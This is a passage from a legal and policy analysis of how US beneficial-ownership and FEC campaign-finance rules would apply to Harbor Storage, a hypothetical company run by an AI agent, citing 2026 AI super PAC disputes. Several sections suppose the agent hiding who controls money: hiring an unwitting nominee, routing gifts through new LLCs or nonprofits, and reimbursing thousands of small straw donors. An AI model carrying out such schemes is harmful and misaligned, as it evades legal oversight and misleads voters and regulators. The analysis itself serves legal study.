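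The arrangement breaks the rules if the nominee has no real power. The IRS does not accept a nominee as the responsible party. When FinCEN adopted the 2016 rule, it told banks that companies have to identify their real owners, not stand-ins. Knowingly giving a bank false information to get an account can also be a crime. But the bank sees a manager's title and signature, and has no duty to look further unless something seems wrong.

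It can be hard to tell whether the answer is false. If the operating agreement lets the manager refuse payments but the manager never does, the manager has significant responsibility on paper and merely fails to exercise it. If the AI agent can dismiss the manager for refusing, the manager's power is probably a sham. The bank would have to read the agreement, and perhaps a private contract as well, to distinguish these cases.

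The Corporate Transparency Act's definition of a beneficial owner excludes a nominee who acts "on behalf of another individual". The exclusion is meant to make the company report the person behind the nominee. Read literally, it does not cover a nominee who acts for an AI agent, because the agent is not an individual. FinCEN's original regulations counted senior officers as beneficial owners, so a nominee with the title of chief executive would have qualified. Harbor Storage might therefore have filed a correct report by naming a chief executive who decided nothing.

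A court could read the act less literally, since Congress plainly wanted the names of people with real control. Even then, the court could not make the company name anyone else, because no other human controls it.

Investigators can still question a nominee, but they may learn less if an AI agent did the hiring. Someone who fronts for a human usually knows who pays them, or can at least describe a meeting or a phone call. A nominee whom the AI agent hired by email may believe that the employer is a busy person who prefers to write. They may be able to provide only the messages and the details of the account that paid their wages, which belongs to Harbor Storage itself.

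## When a company run by AI may pay for politics

Once Harbor Storage has a bank account, it can send $500,000 to a political group as easily as it pays a supplier. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers the federal rules on such payments. Congress wrote them with human donors, unions and ordinary businesses in mind, and no rule expressly covers a payment that a program chose. Whether the payment is legal depends mostly on who receives it, how the company pays tax, and whether anyone foreign took part in the decision.

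### Who counts as a person

Federal campaign finance law applies its limits and bans to any "person". The FEC's definition, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Person*, lists individuals, partnerships, committees, associations, corporations and labour organisations, and ends with "any other organization, or group of persons". An AI agent is none of these, but an LLC is an organisation, and the FEC treated LLCs simply as persons in six opinions between 1995 and 1998, before it adopted a special rule for them.

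If Harbor Storage has no members, it is no longer a group of persons, so it has to qualify as an organisation. It probably qualifies as long as state law recognises it.

The definition of a political committee is narrower. The U.S. Code (2016) limits the term to local party committees, the political funds of companies and unions, and any committee, club, association or "other group of persons" that raises or spends more than $1,000 a year on elections. The Supreme Court has narrowed this last category to groups that a candidate controls or whose major purpose is electing candidates. Harbor Storage mainly sells storage, so it would not become a political committee just by buying election advertisements.

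### Contributions and independent spending

Congress has banned corporations from contributing to federal candidates since 1907. A corporation may set up a separate political fund, but the fund has to rely on voluntary donations, mostly from the company's managers, its shareholders and their families. An ownerless Harbor Storage would have none of these people to ask for donations.

According to the FEC's *Partnership and LLC contributions*, an LLC that the FEC does not treat as a corporation can give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, with the primary and general elections counted separately. It can give a party's national committee up to $44,300 a year, plus $132,900 for each of three special accounts, for a total of $443,000. Harbor Storage therefore cannot give a candidate $500,000 under any tax treatment.

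Independent expenditures have no limit. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), a nonprofit corporation wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate. The Supreme Court held that the government may not stop corporations from independently spending their own money to support or oppose candidates. The majority reasoned that independent spending does not corrupt politicians, because the spender has not arranged it with them. After the ruling, 23 states dropped their limits on independent spending by corporations, according to *Dependence Corruption and Democracy*.

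Two months later, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit extended this reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. The court held that because independent spending does not corrupt, gifts to a group that only spends independently do not corrupt either, so the government may not cap them. The donors in that case were individuals, but later in 2010 the FEC concluded that corporations could also give to such groups, which became known as super PACs.

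Harbor Storage's advertisements have to be independent of the campaign in fact. If Harbor Storage's AI agent asks a candidate's staff or the campaign's own AI agent which districts need advertising, and acts on the answer, the advertisements may count as a contribution in kind, which the law caps or bans. Under FEC rules, spending can also count as coordinated if the campaign and the spender share a supplier who passes on the campaign's plans. Using the same AI model as the campaign should not by itself count as coordination, since the model's developer would normally pass no information from one customer to the other.

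### How the FEC attributes an LLC's contribution

An LLC can choose how it pays federal income tax, and the FEC uses that choice to decide who counts as the donor when the LLC contributes. The rule is in *Contributions by persons other than multicandidate political committees* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

| Tax treatment and members | Whose contribution is it? |
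|---|---|
| Taxed as a corporation, or has publicly traded shares | The company's, under the rules for corporations |
| One human member, not taxed as a corporation | That member's alone |
| Several members, not taxed as a corporation | Both the company's and the members' |
| One member that is another company, not taxed as a corporation | Both the company's and the member's, as in a partnership |
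| No members, not taxed as a corporation | No express rule |

When several members share a contribution, it counts against both the firm's limit and their personal limits. In the FEC's example, four partners share a firm's profits 30, 20, 25 and 25 per cent, and the firm gives a candidate $1,000. The whole $1,000 counts against the firm's limit, and $300, $200, $250 and $250 count against the partners' personal limits. This prevents people from multiplying their limits by forming more firms.

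For years the FEC's commissioners were split 3–3 on how to treat LLC gifts to super PACs. Nossaman's *Donors and Super PACs Beware* describes the case that ended the deadlock, involving two LLC gifts of $100,000 each to one super PAC. The FEC decided to enforce the attribution rule for such gifts from then on. The law firm Holland & Knight (2022) pointed out that the change affects a broad range of LLC gifts, including those nobody meant to disguise.

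An LLC that is not taxed as a corporation must tell the recipient how to attribute the money and affirm that it is eligible to give. If Harbor Storage had one human owner, the AI agent could easily do this by naming that person.

### A contribution with no member behind it

The FEC seems not to have considered an LLC without members. When it proposed the attribution rule in the Federal Register (1998), it described LLCs as entities in which "all members have limited liability protection". If Harbor Storage has no members and has made no tax choice, there are two plausible ways to apply the rule.

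Read literally, the rule treats any LLC that has not chosen a tax classification as a partnership. Policy Soapbox's *FEC Applies LLC Attribution Rules to Super PACs* gives a similar account of LLCs that the tax system disregards and that lack a single human member. A contribution from Harbor Storage would then be attributed to the company and to each of its partners. Because it has no partners, the contribution would count only against the company's own limit of $3,500 per candidate.

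On the other reading, Harbor Storage cannot give at all. The rule requires it to explain how to attribute the contribution, and it has no members to attribute it to. This reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because otherwise a founder could create a hundred ownerless companies and get a hundred new contribution limits.

The founder could avoid this problem by having the company taxed as a corporation, a choice the founder might make anyway to settle the company's position with the IRS. The company then could not give to candidates, but it could give to super PACs, as the FEC's *Commission adopts sample donor response form for contributions by LLCs* (2025) confirms. An LLC taxed as a corporation does not have to supply attribution information. The AI agent could truthfully name Harbor Storage as the donor, and the super PAC would have no reason under this rule to ask who the company's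 members are.

If Harbor Storage and its sister company own each other and neither is taxed as a corporation, attribution can go in a circle. A contribution from Harbor Storage is attributed partly to its only member, the sister company. If the FEC looks through that company to its own member, the attribution returns to Harbor Storage. If the sister company is taxed as a corporation and Harbor Storage is not, Harbor Storage may not contribute to candidates, because the FEC bars contributions from an LLC whose members are all corporations.

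### Federal contractors and straw donors

A company may not contribute while it is negotiating or carrying out a contract with the federal government, and the FEC also applies this ban to gifts to super PACs. Harbor Storage could become subject to the ban by accident if its AI agent accepts orders automatically and a federal agency rents some storage. The company would then have to stop contributing until it has completed the contract.

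Federal law also prohibits contributions in another person's name. Violations usually involve a straw donor, a person or company that gives someone else's money under its own name. For example, an AI agent could try to get $500,000 to a candidate despite the $3,500 limit by giving the money to 143 people to contribute as their own. This would be unlawful whether a human or a program devised the plan.

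It is harder to tell whether Harbor Storage itself is a straw donor. If the company earned the $500,000 by selling storage, the money is its own. But in the ownerless version, the founder supplied the $2 million. In 2016, three commissioners proposed asking whether someone had intentionally funnelled money through a company to evade the reporting rules. If the founder set up Harbor Storage so that the AI agent would pass the money to a super PAC, the founder is the real donor and the payment is unlawful. If the founder wanted a storage business and the agent later decided by itself to make the payment, the founder probably isn't the real donor.

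The operating agreement and the instructions given to the agent would be the best evidence of what the founder intended. The ban covers contributions only, so it would not apply if Harbor Storage bought its own advertisements.

### Foreign companies

The foreign version of Harbor Storage may not pay for any part of a federal election. eCFR's *Prohibition on contributions, donations, expenditures, independent expenditures, and disbursements by foreign nationals* bars foreign nationals from contributing to candidates or parties, or making independent expenditures, in federal, state or local elections. The term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, and any organisation that is formed under foreign law or has its "principal place of business in a foreign country", as SVCAF's *Foreign nationals* quotes the statute.

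The FEC therefore doesn't need to find out who owns the foreign company. Even if its hidden owner were American, the company would still be foreign because it was formed abroad.

A super PAC also breaks the law if it accepts money without making a reasonable inquiry when the facts, such as a transfer from a foreign bank, would lead a reasonable person to ask whether the source is foreign. A committee can protect itself by getting a copy of the donor's current US passport, but an AI agent doesn't have one.

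An LLC formed in Delaware could also be foreign if its principal place of business is abroad. To decide which courts can hear a lawsuit, federal judges look for the place where a corporation's officers direct its activities. Harbor Storage has no officers, and its AI agent might run in Ohio one day and Ireland the next. A founder could avoid this uncertainty by keeping the servers, the bank account and most of the business in the United States.

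### Software built or operated abroad

A foreign owner might instead set up an American subsidiary and let it spend money it earned in the United States. The FEC has long allowed this if no foreign national takes part in the decision. Its regulation forbids foreign nationals to "direct, dictate, control, or directly or indirectly participate in" anyone else's decisions about election spending.

The FEC has applied this rule strictly. In 2022 it announced a settlement with Barry Zekelman, a Canadian steel executive, over $1.75 million that one of his American companies gave to a super PAC. According to Political Law Briefing, the FEC rejected the defence that a US citizen had the final say, because it was enough that Zekelman had taken part in the decision.

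Software is not a foreign national, wherever it comes from, because it is neither an individual nor an organisation. But the people and companies behind it can be. Four cases show how far the rule might reach:

- Harbor Storage downloads a Chinese company's model and runs it in Ohio. The developer knows nothing about Harbor Storage or the payment. This probably isn't participation.
- An Irish company hosts the model and bills Harbor Storage for its use. This probably isn't participation either, any more than supplying a telephone line would be.
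- A Canadian engineer instructs the agent to support candidates who favour cheap electricity for data centres. If the agent then chooses recipients on that basis, the engineer has participated at least indirectly.
- A foreign parent company's own AI agent makes the American subsidiary's decisions. The law treats a program as the tool of whoever uses it, so the parent has participated through its agent.

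Where the software was built therefore matters less than who is using it to make this decision. This reading is also more practical. An engineer who works in California on a temporary visa is a foreign national under these rules. If training a model counted as participating in everything it later decided, almost any company that consulted a large AI model about election spending would break the law.

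A developer might deliberately train a model to favour certain American candidates. The words "indirectly participate" could cover that, but whether they do is unsettled. Zekelman took part in a decision about particular gifts, while the developer would have acted before anyone was considering one. It would also be difficult to prove that the training was deliberate, since the agent's preference for some candidates could come from its ordinary training data.

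### Results for the four versions

The table assumes that any human owner is a US citizen and that the company has no federal contracts, spends its own money and does not coordinate with a campaign.

| Version | $500,000 to a candidate | $500,000 on its own advertisements | $500,000 to a super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active human owner | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Passive human owner | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
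| No owner | Unlawful | Undetermined, but probably lawful in the first 90 days | Undetermined |
| Foreign entity | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Active and passive owners get the same results because no federal rule requires a human to approve a payment. However, a passive owner could unknowingly exceed the contribution limit through smaller contributions. If the owner has personally given a candidate $3,500 and the AI agent sends the same candidate another $3,500 from Harbor Storage, the FEC may attribute both to the owner.

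Whether the ownerless company may pay for politics depends on state law and on its tax treatment. If it is not taxed as a corporation, no federal statute stops it from buying its own advertisements. The payment is therefore probably lawful in the first 90 days. After that, it is unclear whether the company has dissolved, and so whether the payment is lawful.

Gifts to super PACs are less secure. The regulations still contain a $5,000 annual limit on contributions to political committees other than those of candidates and parties, and super PACs are exempt only because of *SpeechNow*. The federal statute still contains the ban on corporate election spending that *Citizens United* held unconstitutional, although the FEC changed its regulations in 2014 to match that ruling. If a court held that the Constitution does not protect an ownerless company's spending, both the limit and the ban might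 apply to it.

Corporate tax treatment therefore removes the attribution problem for Harbor Storage, but it also puts the company's own advertisements under a statutory ban that only the Constitution prevents from being enforced.

### Speech without a speaker

Dan-Cohen imagined an ownerless corporation that kept supporting political candidates who favoured its business after computers took over its management. Reyes recounts the story and notes that the law professor Elizabeth Pollman found it implausible because no humans were involved. Reyes replies that newer technology makes something close to such a corporation possible.

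The argument that the Constitution protects such a company's political spending has five steps:

1. Spending money on political messages is a form of speech that the First Amendment protects.
2. The protection does not disappear because the spender is a corporation.
3. Courts protect corporate speech for the sake of the people who speak through the corporation, the people who hear it, or both.
4. An ownerless company run by AI has human listeners but perhaps no human speaker.
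5. If the listeners' interest is enough by itself, the Constitution protects the company's spending.

The first two steps are settled law. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) established the first for election spending, and *Citizens United* applied the second to candidate elections.

The Supreme Court has given both of the reasons in the third step. *Citizens United* describes corporations as associations of citizens, which suggests that a corporation gets its rights from the people in it. Pollman, as quoted by Reyes, finds that the Court has often extended rights to corporations on this basis. But in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court reasoned that speech's value in informing the public does not depend on who is speaking. An ownerless company has a much better case under *Bellotti*'s reasoning.

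*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that after *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court also gave privately held corporations the right to exercise religion. That 2014 decision, *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, rested on a statute, not the Constitution. The majority explained that the law gives corporations rights in order to protect the humans connected with them. If Harbor Storage had no owners, it would be hard to say who those humans are.

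Someone could dispute the fourth step by arguing that the founder is the speaker. If the founder told the AI agent to support candidates who favour cheap electricity, its advertisements express the founder's view, even after the founder has left. The law already deals with something similar, political gifts made by will. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld contribution limits on a bequest of about $235,000 to the Libertarian Party's national committee. That donor, however, had chosen the recipient. If Harbor Storage's founder said nothing about politics and the AI agent picked the candidates itself, there is little basis for treating the founder as the speaker.

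Kazaryan, writing for the research group The Future of Free Speech, argues that AI is only a tool and that speech rights belong to the people, corporations or other legal entities that create and use it. This view works well for Harbor Storage when it has an owner, whether active or passive. For the ownerless company, it settles the question only if a legal entity with no people in it can have speech rights, and the two sides disagree about that.

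The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* is more doubtful. It points out that the leading free speech cases concerned people's choices to say particular things, and argues that generative AI leaves the law without a clear account of who, if anyone, is speaking. This describes the cases fairly, though the judges who decided them had no reason to consider any other kind of speaker.

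The fifth step is the decisive one. On listeners' interests, Reyes cites the law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton, who concluded that a sufficiently advanced AI could produce speech worthy of protection. Their main reason is that free speech law already gives weight to what audiences can learn and to the danger of government censorship, which both matter whether or not the speaker is human. Similarly, in 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad without first deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights.

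On the other side, Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* argues that speaking on public matters is part of being an autonomous person, and that the nation's founding document secured this freedom for humans. It calls free speech rights for AI models constitutionally suspect. That argument concerns rights for the model, but an ownerless company would claim rights that courts already give to companies.

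The ban on foreign spending gives opponents a stronger argument. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld the ban against two foreigners who lived and worked in the United States, and the Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion. In passages quoted by the Heritage Foundation (2021), the court compared election spending with voting and jury service, which the government may reserve for citizens. American voters might have wanted to hear from the two foreigners, but that did not give the foreigners a right to spend money on elections. A restriction on who takes part in self-government can therefore be upheld despite listeners' interest in hearing the speaker.

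Harbor Storage could reply that the *Bluman* court counted American corporations as members of the political community, though the court was presumably thinking of corporations with Americans in them. The court also read the ban as letting foreigners speak about political issues, as long as they did not urge a vote for or against a candidate. An ownerless company might likewise be free to advertise for cheaper electricity but not for a candidate who promises it.

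A court could also treat the message differently from the methods used to spread it. *Corporations First Amendment Rights and Algorithmic Cocoons* (2026) argues that existing doctrine can distinguish core editorial expression from systems that optimise people's behaviour. Under that approach, the text of Harbor Storage's advertisement might get full protection, while the AI agent's system for targeting it at particular voters might get less.

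The listeners' interest makes it difficult to ban a message merely because software wrote it. That interest gives weaker support to a right of ownerless companies to spend money on candidates, because *Bluman* allows the government to limit who pays for election campaigns. No court has decided which principle applies when an American company has no humans behind it.

### Ballot measures and lobbying

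*Bellotti* protects companies' right to spend on ballot measures, which are proposed laws that citizens vote on directly. Even the foreign version of Harbor Storage might be able to spend on one. In 2021 the FEC dismissed a complaint about a foreign-owned mining company's spending on a Montana measure, because federal law bans foreign money in "elections" and the FEC does not usually count a ballot measure as one. Some states, including Ohio since 2024, have their own bans on foreign spending on ballot measures. Any version of the company could also hire a lobbyist. The federal lobbying statute defines a lobbyist as an individual who is paid to make lobbying contacts, so an AI agent that emailed members of Congress for Harbor Storage would not be one. The company might then not have to register, although it would if it employed a human to do enough of the same work.

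### The nearest real cases

No FEC opinion, complaint or enforcement case about AI-directed spending has come to light. The FEC has dealt with AI mainly as a way of making deceptive advertisements. In September 2024 it declined to write new regulations on AI in campaign advertising and instead explained how its existing ban on impersonating candidates and parties applies to AI (FEC, *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Commissioner Dara Lindenbaum called the statute "technology neutral" (State and Federal Communications, 2024). That suggests a company cannot escape the rules by using an AI agent, but it does not help identify the donor when the company has no members.

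In *I Donated to Sherrod Brown via ChatGPT*, Hodges (2025) describes asking OpenAI's agent to give $50 to a Senate candidate. The agent found the donation page and selected the amount, then handed control back to Hodges to complete the form. Hodges chose the candidate and the sum, so this was an ordinary human donation. Hodges suspected that the agent could have completed the payment alone if it had been logged in to an account with a saved card.

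StarkFreedom, a super PAC launched in September 2026, uses AI much more widely. Griffiths's *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* (2026) reports that AI would do its research, polling, legal drafting, advertisements and digital operations. Its founder, the New Hampshire activist Aaron Day, planned to spend up to $2.5 million helping third-party candidates take votes from Republicans. Ballot Access News' *Aaron Day Organizes Stark Freedom PAC and Plans to Spend $2,500,000* (2026) lists six Senate candidates, four of them Libertarians. In October, Raw Story's *Spoiler campaigns deployed by political operative who cost the GOP in 2016* (2026) still described Day as directing the money. Since Day set the aim and directed the spending, StarkFreedom is closer to Harbor Storage with an active owner than Griffiths's headline suggests.

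AI agents had more control over the budget in an experiment that autumn. *Building a fully automated political ads agency* (Bohrnsen, 2026) describes four teams of AI agents that each received $100 a week to advertise a newsletter about AI and politics on Instagram. In each team, one agent acted as the boss and decided how to divide the money between advertisements. After four weeks the teams were attracting nearly three times as many subscribers as in the first week, at less than half the cost per subscriber. Meta, which owns Instagram, blocked eight of their advertisements for breaking its policies. The teams promoted research and not candidates, so their spending did not count as independent expenditures, but the same setup could buy election advertisements if someone gave it a different goal.

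The AI industry's own election spending is a separate matter, because humans direct it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and non-disclosing nonprofits before the 2026 midterm elections. In May, the group filed an FEC complaint accusing two super PACs of hiding how they spent their money by paying through shell companies, as described in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). The complaint does not allege that software chose the payments.

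A founder who wanted certainty could ask the FEC for an advisory opinion before leaving Harbor Storage, but the FEC needs four votes to issue one. It had only two members in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). The Senate was due to vote December 7 on nominees who would restore the FEC's quorum (Greenwood, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, 2026).

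## What donor disclosure reveals and where the trail ends

If Harbor Storage gives $500,000 to a super PAC, its advertisements will carry the super PAC's name, not Harbor Storage's. To find out who paid, a voter has to look up the super PAC's reports in the FEC's public database. Congress requires these reports so that voters can see whose money is behind a campaign, and eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld similar disclosure rules.

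What a voter can find out about Harbor Storage depends on the route the money takes.

| Route | Who files, and on which form? | When? | Whose name does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a super PAC | The super PAC, on FEC Form 3X | Monthly or quarterly, and just before and after the election | Harbor Storage's, and in some cases its owner's |
| Through a nonprofit to a super PAC | The super PAC, on Form 3X, and the nonprofit, on IRS Form 990 | As above for Form 3X, and up to ten and a half months after the end of the year for Form 990 | The nonprofit's |
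| Through a second LLC to a super PAC | The super PAC, on Form 3X | As above | The second LLC's |
| Harbor Storage's own advertisements | Harbor Storage, on FEC Form 5 | Within 24 or 48 hours for large sums | Harbor Storage's |

### Straight to a super PAC

A super PAC's Form 3X lists every donor who gives it more than $200 in a calendar year. According to ISPolitical's *FEC Form 3X Explained*, a guide for committee treasurers, each entry must include the donor's name, mailing address, occupation and employer. A company has no occupation or employer, so its entry can be just a name and an address.

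If Harbor Storage has one human owner and does not pay tax as a corporation, the FEC's attribution rule requires the report to name the owner. A passive owner might first learn of the payment from a journalist who read the report. If the company pays tax as a corporation, the report lists only "Harbor Storage LLC" and an address, which could be a rented mailbox. State formation papers often don't name the owners either.

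Outsiders can sometimes work out who is behind a company. American Mission, a super PAC that backs Republicans friendly to the AI industry, reported receiving $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, Inc. The watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) cited earlier news coverage to link that company to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software firm Palantir. If Harbor Storage had no owner, a journalist who tried the same would at best find its founder.

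A donor's name can also come out only after the election. The last report before the 2026 election was due on October 22 and covered gifts up to October 14. If Harbor Storage gave the $500,000 on October 20, the super PAC did not have to name it until December 3, a month after the vote. In the last weeks before the election, a super PAC must report large advertising purchases within 24 hours, but those reports do not cover who gave it the money.

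Some groups may plan around these dates. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center accused Lead Left PAC, a super PAC less than three weeks old, of "strategically gaming federal reporting deadlines" to avoid naming its donors. The PAC had already spent more than $2.4 million on Democratic primaries in three states.

Harbor Storage would become visible sooner if it bought the advertisements itself. It would have to file a report by the end of October 21 for an advertisement that first ran on October 20.

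### What the forms leave out

None of these forms has a line for who, or what, decided to make the payment. Form 5 is the one Harbor Storage would complete itself. Under the FEC's (2013) instructions, a company gives its name and address, the dates and amounts, whom it paid, and which candidate it supported or opposed. It also states the "purpose" of each payment, but this means the type of advertisement, such as a television spot.

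The filer must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that it did not coordinate the spending with a candidate or party. This is the only part of the form that concerns how the decision was made, and it covers only outside influence. A company would give the same answer whether its owner or its AI agent chose the candidate.

An AI agent could probably complete the form alone. According to the FEC's *Help for On-line Form 5*, a first-time filer signs in with an email address, and electronic filers sign by typing a name. The instructions require the signature of "the person making the independent expenditure", which here is the company. It is unclear what force a certification under penalty of perjury has if no human made it.

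Form 9 comes closer to requiring a company to disclose who controls it. The form covers television and radio advertisements that mention a candidate shortly before an election without urging a vote for or against them. A company that spends more than $10,000 a year on these must file by the end of the next day, according to the FEC's *Other filers*. It must identify any person who shares or exercises direction or control over its activities. If Harbor Storage had an active owner, it would name them. If it had no owner and the AI agent directed it, the company could leave the line blank without lying, because the agent is not a legal person.

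Form 3X has no such line for donors. The super PAC names its own treasurer, but not whoever at Harbor Storage decided to give.

### Through a nonprofit

Suppose Harbor Storage instead gives the $500,000 to a 501(c)(4) organisation, which later donates to a super PAC. The super PAC names the nonprofit as its donor. The nonprofit's annual tax return, Form 990, lists its directors and larger grants, but the public version does not name its donors. Since 2020, 501(c)(4) organisations have not had to give the IRS their donors' names either, although they must keep them in their own records.

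The return also comes too late to inform voters. For a gift in October 2026, a nonprofit that uses the calendar year has until May 2027 to file and can extend the deadline to November 2027. A new group may have no return on record during the election it was set up for. Big Tent Project registered in Delaware on February 12, 2020, the day after Bernie Sanders won the New Hampshire primary. Campaign Legal Center (2021) found no record that the group had filed a return by the time of its complaint to the FEC.

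If the nonprofit buys election advertisements itself, it files Form 5, whose instructions require it to name anyone who gave more than $200 to further those advertisements. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit held that such groups must also name people who gave for federal election purposes more generally. Harbor Storage could still avoid being named by donating to the nonprofit's general work. But if its AI agent emailed the nonprofit to ask for advertisements in a particular Senate race, the nonprofit would have to name the company.

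An investigator who obtained the nonprofit's private records would find a transfer from Harbor Storage's bank account. A direct gift would have revealed the same company name, so giving through the nonprofit hides the company from the public but does not hide the AI agent any further.

### Public First Action's unnamed donors

Groups that want to influence AI policy used this route in 2026. Humans directed all of the spending described here, and nothing suggests that an AI agent chose any of it.

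Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) organisation that supports stronger AI safeguards and funds three super PACs. Its only publicly disclosed donor, Anthropic, had given $20 million on the condition that the money not influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* therefore calculated that at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action had passed to the super PACs came from donors it had not named.

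Public First Action told Transformer that it has a policy of not commenting on its donors. A spokesperson said the group was speaking up for Americans who want AI safeguards, and accused "anti-regulatory voices" of trying to buy the election. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher, appeared in the reports of one of the super PACs because he had given it $500,000 directly. He said that using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard". The practice is standard in American politics, but it doesn't show voters where the money came from.

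The condition on Anthropic's $20 million gift keeps that money out of the super PACs, but the nonprofit can use it to pay for other work, which leaves more of its other donors' money for elections.

The rival network, Leading the Future, wants lighter regulation. Its main super PAC names its donors, who include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. The difference, according to Transformer, is that Build American AI was not passing money to super PACs.

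The $5.5 million figure dates from the spring. By April, Public First Action had more than $50 million, one of its leaders told Axios (*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*). Public First then spent about $15 million in a June primary for a New York seat in Congress, supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law. The total from unnamed donors may therefore be much higher now, although the super PACs did name some of the later donors. One was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

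Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that just after the November election, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left, and Bores had lost his primary. The $79 million includes only what super PACs reported spending, so it leaves out whatever the nonprofits spent on advertisements about AI that did not mention an election.

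### Through a second LLC

Harbor Storage's AI agent could also form a second LLC, send it the $500,000, and have it give the money to the super PAC. The super PAC would report the second LLC as the donor. The attribution rule would add Harbor Storage's name if Harbor Storage owned the second LLC and that LLC was not taxed as a corporation. If the second LLC was taxed as a corporation, the public would see only a new company with no history.

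This is a clear straw donor scheme, unlike a general donation to a nonprofit, but nothing in the super PAC's report would show that. Someone would have to notice that the company was new, had no visible business, and could hardly have earned $500,000.

Watchdog groups look for this pattern. Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint against Ardleigh Impact Corporation, which registered in Delaware in 2023 and gave more than $2.5 million to six federal committees starting in February 2024. The group alleged that people it could not identify from public records had used the company to hide their own contributions.

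The FEC has let companies related to a federal contractor contribute if they are genuinely separate and use their own money, so a gift through a related company is not always a straw donation. Transformer reports that the AI company Perplexity, which is barred from contributing because it is a federal contractor, had a legally separate entity called Perplex AI that gave $100,000 to the super PAC Leading the Future. The super PAC's report does not show whether Perplex AI met either condition.

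### Companies on the receiving end

Super PACs must also report whom they pay, and the payee, like a donor, can be an unknown company. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center accused two super PACs in the Leading the Future network, American Mission and Think Big, of hiding the real recipients of their money. Humans directed this spending too.

Think Big, which backs Democrats, had paid 96.8% of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had paid 94.4% to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both LLCs were formed in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and listed Nevada mail centres as their addresses. Neither had a website, and the watchdog could find only one other client for either, American Mission's affiliate in Florida. Yet the super PACs reported paying them for services including polling, television advertising, text messages and, in one case, banking fees.

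A political committee does not normally have to report whom its suppliers hire. In 1983, the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it could report its media company without reporting whom that company hired, because the company was separate from the campaign, negotiated at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that the two LLCs fail this test.

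The FEC has enforced this rule before, against Woody Jenkins's 1996 Senate campaign in Louisiana. The campaign paid for telephone services through its media company, which had no part in the telephone work, because Jenkins did not want to disclose payments to a firm connected to the white supremacist David Duke. The campaign later settled with the FEC.

The super PACs' best defence may be a narrower reading that three commissioners adopted in 2022. They voted to dismiss a complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, which, according to Campaign Legal Center (2022), had moved more than $750 million through companies such as American Made Media Consultants. In their view, a committee must report the suppliers paid by a company it hires only if that company merely passes the money along. If Lantern and Summit Ridge chose and supervised the suppliers themselves, they might meet that standard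 even with one client each.

By October, The Intercept had found that the Leading the Future network had moved more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, about three times the amount in the original complaint. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The FEC has not ruled on the allegations.

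An AI could also run a company that a super PAC hires. If a super PAC paid Harbor Storage to buy its advertising, the PAC's report would list Harbor Storage and the amount, and a reader would assume that a person there had done the work.

### Gifts of $200 or less

An AI agent might avoid large payments. According to the FEC, House and Senate campaigns name an individual donor only if that donor gives more than $200 in an election cycle. They report smaller gifts as a single total. Congress set a threshold partly to spare campaigns paperwork and partly because it is hard to buy much influence for $200.

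The disclosure threshold could also let an AI agent hide a large donation by splitting it into small ones. If Harbor Storage's agent found 2,500 people willing to give $200 each and reimbursed them, a candidate could receive the full $500,000 without listing any of them. At $50 each, the agent would need 10,000 people, and the campaign would not even have to record their names. Reimbursing them would be illegal at any amount. A human could run the same scheme, but recruiting and paying thousands of people takes a lot of work, which an AI agent could do for little money.

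The biggest donation platforms close part of this gap. ActBlue, which Democrats use, and WinRed, its Republican counterpart, collect money for campaigns and pass it on. The FEC treats them as intermediaries, so they must report the name of every donor whose gift they forward, however small the gift. Someone who searched these reports could find all 2,500 donors, but the reports would not show that one AI agent had organised them.

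A harder case involves no reimbursement. Suppose 10,000 people let a personal finance agent spend from their accounts and give up to $50 a month to causes it predicts they would like. If the agent sends all the gifts to one candidate, each person has given their own money and is the true donor, so there may be no violation. The public record would show broad support from small donors, even though one program chose the candidate. If the users had authorised the agent only to pay bills, the gifts would be unauthorised charges, and some users would notice and complain.

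Donation platforms mostly check the card and take the donor's word for everything else. Donors typically enter a card number and billing address, then tick boxes to confirm that they are citizens or permanent residents and are using their own money. ActBlue began to require the card's security code only in 2024, after criticism from Republican officials. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum ordered an investigation of online donation platforms, citing 237 donations that ActBlue had detected in 30 days that were made with prepaid cards from foreign internet addresses. Americans abroad may lawfully give, so this number does not show how many of the donations were illegal. The order also came from a president whose opponents use ActBlue.

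None of these checks establishes whether a person or an AI agent is making the donation. An agent with a real person's saved card can supply the right number, address and security code. It can also tick the boxes, and if the person is a citizen spending their own money, the answers will be true.

### Laws that trace the original source

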